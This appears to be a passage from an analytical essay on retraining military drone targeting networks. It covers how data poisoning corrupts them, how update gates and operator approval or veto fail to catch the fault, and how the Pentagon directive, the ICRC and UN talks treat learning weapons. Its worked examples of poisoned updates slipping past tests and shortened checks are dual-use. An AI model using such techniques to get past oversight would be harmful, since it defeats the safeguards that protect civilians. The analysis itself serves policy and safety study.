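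If something goes wrong, the army can quickly reload the old network, provided it has kept a copy. Reloading undoes the damage to the parameters but leaves the bad images in the training set, so next Sunday's network could have the same fault. Analysts can use the signed record of changes to trace when the bad images arrived and which networks trained on them. If the images arrived in March, every network since then is suspect, and the last clean one may not recognise the enemy's current camouflage. For the language-model agent at headquarters, the army would also have to restore the stored notes.

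### What Directive 3000.09 requires after a change

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, whose 2023 text is still the latest public version, requires parts of this gate.

Section 3 contains the rules on rapid reprogramming with new data and on testing later changes, and it also applies to semi-autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense wants testers to use automated tools wherever feasible. The Pentagon's operational test office can require extra tests for each new or revised "operating state". Changes to how the weapon moves between states may require new tests of the whole system.

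The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", and it is unclear how this applies to a neural network. The definition suits software with a list of modes, such as searching, tracking and waiting for approval. Retraining does not change that list, so on a narrow reading it creates no new state to test. But a network's parameters also form a long vector, so on a broad reading every update creates a new state. The general duty to test changes applies either way, though the directive does not specify how many tests are enough. Under the directive, a Pentagon office oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

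The directive's monitoring requirements are also uneven. The military must monitor every weapon for changes in design or surroundings that call for more testing, but only paragraph 4.1, on weapons that need senior approval, expressly adds "data inputs". The drone that waits for an operator's approval doesn't need senior approval, so the directive imposes no express duty to monitor its data, even if the army retrains it every week. The agent at headquarters isn't a weapon, so neither duty applies to it. According to Just Security, it is also unclear where agents that plan and carry out several steps would fall under the Pentagon's policy.

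Under paragraph 4.1, a changed autonomous weapon is no longer covered by its senior approval if features such as its algorithms or the enemy's expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon. The directive gives no examples, but the table suggests how officials might reasonably apply this test to an autonomous version of the drone.

| Change since approval | Substantially different? |
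| --- | --- |
| One Sunday's retraining, with the same network design, targets and roads | Probably not |
| A year of such Sundays | Possibly, if the network now behaves very differently from the approved one |
| A new type of network | Probably, if it could fail in ways the earlier tests did not cover |
| Fuel tankers added to the list of targets | Yes |
| Retraining because the enemy has started using white sheets | Arguable; it depends on whether officials expected new disguises |
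| A switch from retraining on Sundays to learning in flight | Almost certainly, because nobody can test each new network before the drone uses it |

It makes more sense to judge a network by what it does than by its code alone. If "algorithm" meant only the code, retraining would never change it, and a network with a backdoor would count as the same algorithm as a clean one. The wording also supports comparing the updated network with the approved weapon rather than with last week's version, so an army should not be able to avoid a review by splitting a large change into small weekly updates.

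The directive can consistently require both quick reprogramming and retesting, since an army can be able to change a network quickly and still test it before use. But screening and testing delay each update. Suppose it takes a week to collect images of a new disguise, two weeks to quarantine them and another week to try the candidate network on two drones. The whole fleet can then recognise the disguise after four weeks. If the enemy changes its disguise every six weeks, the fleet is up to date for two weeks in six. Without the quarantine, it would be up to date for four. If the enemy changes its disguise every month, a network that goes through both quarantine and testing is always out of date by the time the fleet receives it.

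Automated tests save little of this time, because most of it is spent waiting for evidence. The White House memorandum that ordered the directive's rewrite also called for standard test methods for national-security AI by early October. The agencies may keep these methods secret, so it's hard to know whether the methods address the problem.

An army could shorten the checks on updates that only make the drone more cautious, such as teaching it to ignore pipe lorries, and keep the full checks for any update that would make it flag more vehicles. Lorry drivers would be safer, but an enemy that wanted the drone to ignore its launchers would then use poisoned data to produce the kind of update that gets the shorter checks.

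## What corrupted learning does to oversight in each class

Suppose the enemy's 40 mislabelled pictures of lorries carrying pipes get into one Sunday's update. The new network gives lorries carrying pipes a score of 0.8, just enough to set off an alert. It passes the army's tests because no test image shows such a lorry. All 20 drones then receive it.

### When a person approves each attack

In the semi-autonomous version, the bad update changes what appears on the operators' screens, but no drone fires until an operator agrees. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the fleet proposes 100 targets, of which 90 are launchers and ten are lorries carrying pipes. Operators with independent information, such as scouts' reports, might catch 70% of the errors, so the drones would hit three lorries. Operators who see only the drone's picture might catch 20%, so the drones would hit eight.

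Information is independent here if the bad update could not have affected it. A second drone over the same road provides no independent information, because it has the same network and will give the lorry much the same score. A second operator looking at the same picture helps a little. If the two operators' mistakes were unrelated, 10 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 6.4 lorries would get past both. But the same tarpaulin will probably mislead both operators, so the real number would be closer to eight.

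The operators also based their trust in the drone on how the old network performed. People check less carefully when a machine is usually right, and the screen doesn't show that this week's alerts may be less reliable than last week's.

Their mistakes can then become training data. Suppose the software records every approval as "launcher" and every refusal as "truck". It adds the ten new pictures of pipe lorries to the 50 it already has, 40 of which are labelled "launcher". In the earlier simplified model, the network's score for a kind of vehicle settles at the share of pictures of that kind of vehicle labelled "launcher".

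| Operators | Lorries attacked | Pipe-lorry pictures labelled "launcher" | Next week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catch seven of the ten errors | 3 | 43 of 60 (72%) | The drones stop flagging these lorries |
| Catch two | 8 | 48 of 60 (80%) | The drones still flag them |
| Approve everything | 10 | 50 of 60 (83%) | The drones flag them with a higher score |

Careful operators repair the network as well as protecting this week's drivers. If operators are careless, they perpetuate the fault even after the enemy stops supplying bad pictures.

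Operators who miss errors also make the network look more accurate than it is. If the army measures accuracy by how often operators approve a proposal, a network that is right 90% of the time scores 98% with operators who catch two errors in 100 proposals, and 93% with careful ones. If the army labelled its test images in the same way, its update gate could end up favouring updates that have the fault.

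The army could avoid this by training only on approvals that a scout or an analyst has confirmed. It would lose a lot of data, but most of the lost approvals would only repeat the network's own output under an operator's name.

### When a person can only veto

In the supervised version, a lorry survives only if the operator notices the fault within 20 seconds. A failed motor might set off a warning light, but when a poisoned network mistakes a lorry for a launcher, the operator sees the same thing as when a healthy network finds a real one.

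Suppose operators examine six in ten countdowns before they end, and catch 70% of the errors they examine. They stop 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the wrong attacks, so the drones hit about six lorries out of ten instead of three. The extra lorries are hit because nobody examined their countdowns. If the drones had needed approval, they could not have attacked those lorries before an operator looked.

Even that is probably too generous. Calling a scout to ask what is on a lorry takes time, so a 20-second countdown pushes operators back to relying on the drone's own picture. If they catch only 20% of the errors they examine, they stop 12% of the wrong attacks, and the drones hit about nine lorries.

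A bad update can also take up more of the operators' time. If the network starts flagging twice as many vehicles, more countdowns overlap, and operators examine a smaller share of the flagged vehicles just when the network has become less reliable.

An operator who recognised a pattern could ask for the whole fleet to stop. But if the odd alerts from the ten lorries are spread at random among 20 operators, fewer than one operator in ten will see more than one. Somebody has to collect the refusals from all 20 operators during the day, because a weekly review would come after most of the attacks.

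### When nobody can intervene

The unsupervised drone attacks whatever its new network selects, and the commander's estimate of the danger is now far too low. Suppose there are 40 civilian trucks in the search area. With the old network and a threshold of 0.8, the commander expected 0.04 wrong selections. If ten of the trucks are carrying pipes, the new network could select all ten, 250 times the number the commander expected.

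The drone still has only one missile, though, so it can destroy at most one of them. Some limits that people set before launch don't depend on the network, so they still restrict the harm.

| Limit | Does it still work after the bad update? |
| --- | --- |
| One missile | Yes |
| A timer that ends the search after two hours | Yes |
| A fixed search area | Yes, unless false navigation signals mislead the drone about where it is |
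| A road closed to civilian traffic | Yes, because there are no lorries to misidentify |
| An instruction to attack only launchers | No, because the network now treats pipe lorries as launchers |
| A threshold of 0.8 | No, because the lorries now reach it |

A cautious commander should therefore ask what would happen if the network were wrong about every vehicle. An error might waste a missile on a closed military road, but on a motorway it would kill a driver. It would be reckless to rely on the network's test score to rule that out.

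The limits are safe only if learning can't alter them. Engineers could keep the timer and the boundaries of the search area in separate software that training never changes. If the drone learned where to search from its own record of past finds, a few decoys could move the search area as well.

A bad update can also make the network fail to detect launchers. Operators then have nothing to approve or veto, so all three versions of the drone miss the same launchers.

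### Twenty drones with one fault

Suppose each of the 20 drones trained its own network separately, and each network had a 5% chance of developing a serious fault in a given week. On average, one drone would develop a fault that week. The chance that all 20 would do so is 0.05^20, which is practically zero.

Now suppose all 20 drones receive the same update, which again has a 5% chance of being faulty. The average is still one faulty drone a week, but each week the entire fleet has a 5% chance of failing together. Over a year, the chance of this happening at least once is 93%.

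When learning is corrupted, operators who must approve each attack can no longer use one drone to check another. Operators who can only veto attacks may face many false countdowns at once. If no one supervises the drones, a fleet of 20 limited to one missile each can still make 20 wrong attacks, so a commander who wants to limit the harm also needs a limit for the whole fleet.

The army could keep the last fully tested network on four of the drones. If those four gave pipe lorries a score of 0.1 while the other 16 gave them 0.8, software could report the disagreement before anyone fired. However, the four drones would miss newer disguises, and the comparison would fail if the bad pictures had arrived before the older network was trained.

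One advantage of shared updates is that once engineers have corrected a fault, they can send the correction to all 20 drones at once.

### The argument against learning in operation

All this happened with updates that the army could test beforehand. Some critics would rule out weapons that change themselves during use, and their case comes down to a short argument:

1. Officials approve a weapon because of how it behaved in tests.
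2. Learning changes how the weapon behaves.
3. The change takes effect before anyone can test it.
4. The approval therefore no longer covers the weapon in use.

The first premise is mostly right, but officials could approve a range of behaviour instead of one fixed network. The toy network from earlier has a single parameter, which starts at 1.6, and it flags vehicles with a long cylinder while the parameter stays above about 1.39. If engineers limit the total change from learning to 0.2, the parameter can't fall below 1.4, and the drone will keep flagging launchers. Officials could reasonably approve every version in that range.

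The limit has to apply to the total distance from the approved network. If it applied to each update separately, five steps of 0.05 in the same direction would be enough to make the drone miss launchers. The limit would also stop the toy network from learning to ignore pipe lorries, which might be the most useful thing it could learn. The safe range is harder to work out for a real network, where small changes to millions of parameters may have a large effect on how it classifies one kind of truck.

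The second premise is too broad. A drone that learns to correct for a warm camera may select the same targets as before, only more reliably. Learning matters here only if it can change which vehicles the drone attacks. That can include learning to navigate, because a drone that has learned the wrong position could search the wrong road.

Update gates address the third premise. If the army retrains on Sunday and tests the candidate before release, the change doesn't take effect untested, although the pipe lorries show that a test can miss it. The premise still holds for a drone that changes its network in flight. Such a drone could run a small test of its own, but if the new network made no mistakes on 200 stored pictures of trucks, that would show only that its false-match rate was probably below 1.5%. A rate near that limit could mean 30 wrongly flagged trucks a week instead of two.

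Defenders of adaptation reply that a frozen model becomes unreliable too. Officials approved the drone after testing it against green tarpaulins, but those tests are a poor guide to its performance once the enemy switches to white sheets. This is a good argument against assuming that freezing a network keeps it safe, and it suggests that approval of a frozen model should expire when conditions change or after a fixed time.

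But a network that keeps learning is the worse case. A frozen network gives the same score to the same picture every time, so testers can photograph some launchers under white sheets and find out how the fielded drone will handle them. If the network is still changing, their results may be out of date before they finish.

So the argument works against a weapon that changes its own target recognition in flight, without tight limits, and fires without approval, but not against tested retraining at a base. With the semi-autonomous drone, the operator is the last test of an untested change before the drone strikes a lorry. The operators who catch two errors in ten are a weak test.

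### What the Red Cross wants to ban

The laws of war forbid weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that using a weapon whose output people can't understand, predict or explain is "tantamount to blind firing". It is more concerned when machine learning lets a weapon's functioning change after an attack has begun, so that the weapon uses force in ways its user did not foresee. It concludes that such weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and therefore already illegal.

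Whether a weapon that retrains changes before or during an attack depends on when the attack legally begins. Lawyers disagree about this, but the ICRC thinks an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it. On that view, a drone that retrains itself during a ten-hour search is changing in the middle of an attack, while a drone that received a new network the day before takeoff changed before the attack began.

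The ICRC also wants commanders to assess every possible strike beforehand, for the whole area and time in which the weapon is active. A commander could attempt this with a frozen network over a closed road. With a network that learns in flight, the commander would also have to foresee what it would learn, perhaps from an enemy trying to mislead it.

For changes between attacks, the ICRC says states must carry out a new legal review if learning affects how a weapon selects or engages targets, but it does not say how large the effect must be. If every weekly update counted, lawyers would have to review the drone 52 times a year, and they probably would not read the later files very closely.

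The ICRC wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, and lists those that use machine learning as likely examples. This goes further than its argument about weapons that change during an attack, because it could also cover the launcher-hunting drone, which uses machine learning but has a frozen network. A joint appeal by the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general, quoted in Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), went further still by describing machine-learning algorithms as "fundamentally unpredictable software".

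That description doesn't fit a frozen network very well. Nobody can read the network's reasons from its parameters, but testers can measure how often it is wrong in known conditions. How a landmine works is easy to explain, but nobody can predict who will step on it. The ICRC's more careful demand, that users be able to predict a weapon's effects with reasonable certainty, is the better standard for both.

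The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is not asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons, Al-Monitor (2026) reports. Air-defence systems generally use simple, rule-based software, according to the ICRC. It would restrict the weapons it does not want banned, for instance by limiting how long and where they operate and how many targets they can engage. These limits would still hold after a bad update to the weapon's software. The ICRC would also allow attacks only on things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and rocket launchers, but that limit fails if the weapon has learned to mistake lorries for launchers.

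The ICRC reasons that if an army can feasibly use a weapon that lets a person step in before a strike, and this would reduce harm to civilians, the law may require the army to choose it. An army with a working radio link and doubts about its latest update would then find it hard to justify sending the version of the drone that has no operator.

### The wording in the UN talks

Under the draft that the UN expert group (the GGE on LAWS) was working from in December 2025, states should make sure that a weapon can't "significantly" change its own mission parameters, for example by learning in real time, unless a person intervenes.

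The draft does not define "mission parameters", and the bad update shows why it should. If the phrase means the area, duration and type of target in the commander's order, a drone that learns in flight to attack pipe lorries has not modified any of them, because the target type in the order is still "launchers". The wording would cover this fault only if the type of target included what the network actually recognises as a target. "Significantly" is also open to argument, since a tiny change to the network can put one group of drivers in much greater danger.

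Under a more relevant clause, states should review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. These would include changes to the network, but the clause doesn't clearly require states to review them before the weapon uses them.

Early in 2026, some participants complained that the draft no longer included earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will, WILPF's disarmament programme. Similar language had returned by July, and the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed it, along with a ban on using these weapons where nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires.

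Shortly before the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, Turkey said it understood paragraph 36(d) to still allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorised, according to a United Nations transcript. A government that shared this view could argue that a drone may keep learning as long as it stays within its assigned area and time.

The adopted definition may also cover more than the drone, because it includes weapons and technological components "operating together". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues that the definition could therefore cover parts of a loose network of sensors and computers, and perhaps make them subject to legal review. If so, lawyers might have to examine the server that combines the drones' updates, which would be sensible because a fault there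 reaches all 20 drones. But the report is not a treaty, and the review conference in November gave no mandate to negotiate one.

### The military case for adaptation

The best military argument against slow updates is that they also get people killed. Suppose the drone normally detects six of the ten launchers that pass each week, and a new disguise cuts this to two. If it takes four weeks to collect images, quarantine them and test a new network, 16 more launchers escape in that time, and their crews can keep firing at soldiers and towns.

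A newer network may also be safer for civilians, because it can learn to recognise the local pipe lorries that the old one keeps flagging. The laws of war require armies to do everything feasible to verify their targets, so a commander who knows the current network is out of date and has a better one available arguably ought to switch. In the tests on image recognisers described earlier, one adaptive method made fewer errors under attack than a frozen model made when it was not under attack.

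This is a strong case for quick retraining but a weaker one for learning in flight. Launchers under the new disguise don't set off alerts, so the drone can't learn about them from its operator's decisions.

Learning during use makes more sense when the enemy changes faster than anyone at a base can respond and a mistake does little harm. For example, a jammer might face a radar that changes its signal within a second. If the jammer learned the wrong response, it might waste power or disrupt someone's radio, but it would not fire a missile at the wrong target.

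An army that wanted its armed drones to learn in flight could put two networks on each drone, the approved one and a copy that keeps learning, and let the drone select a vehicle only if both gave it a score of at least 0.8. Bad data could then never make the drone select a truck that the approved network would have rejected. But the drone couldn't learn to recognise new disguises this way, and an enemy could still teach the copy to ignore launchers.
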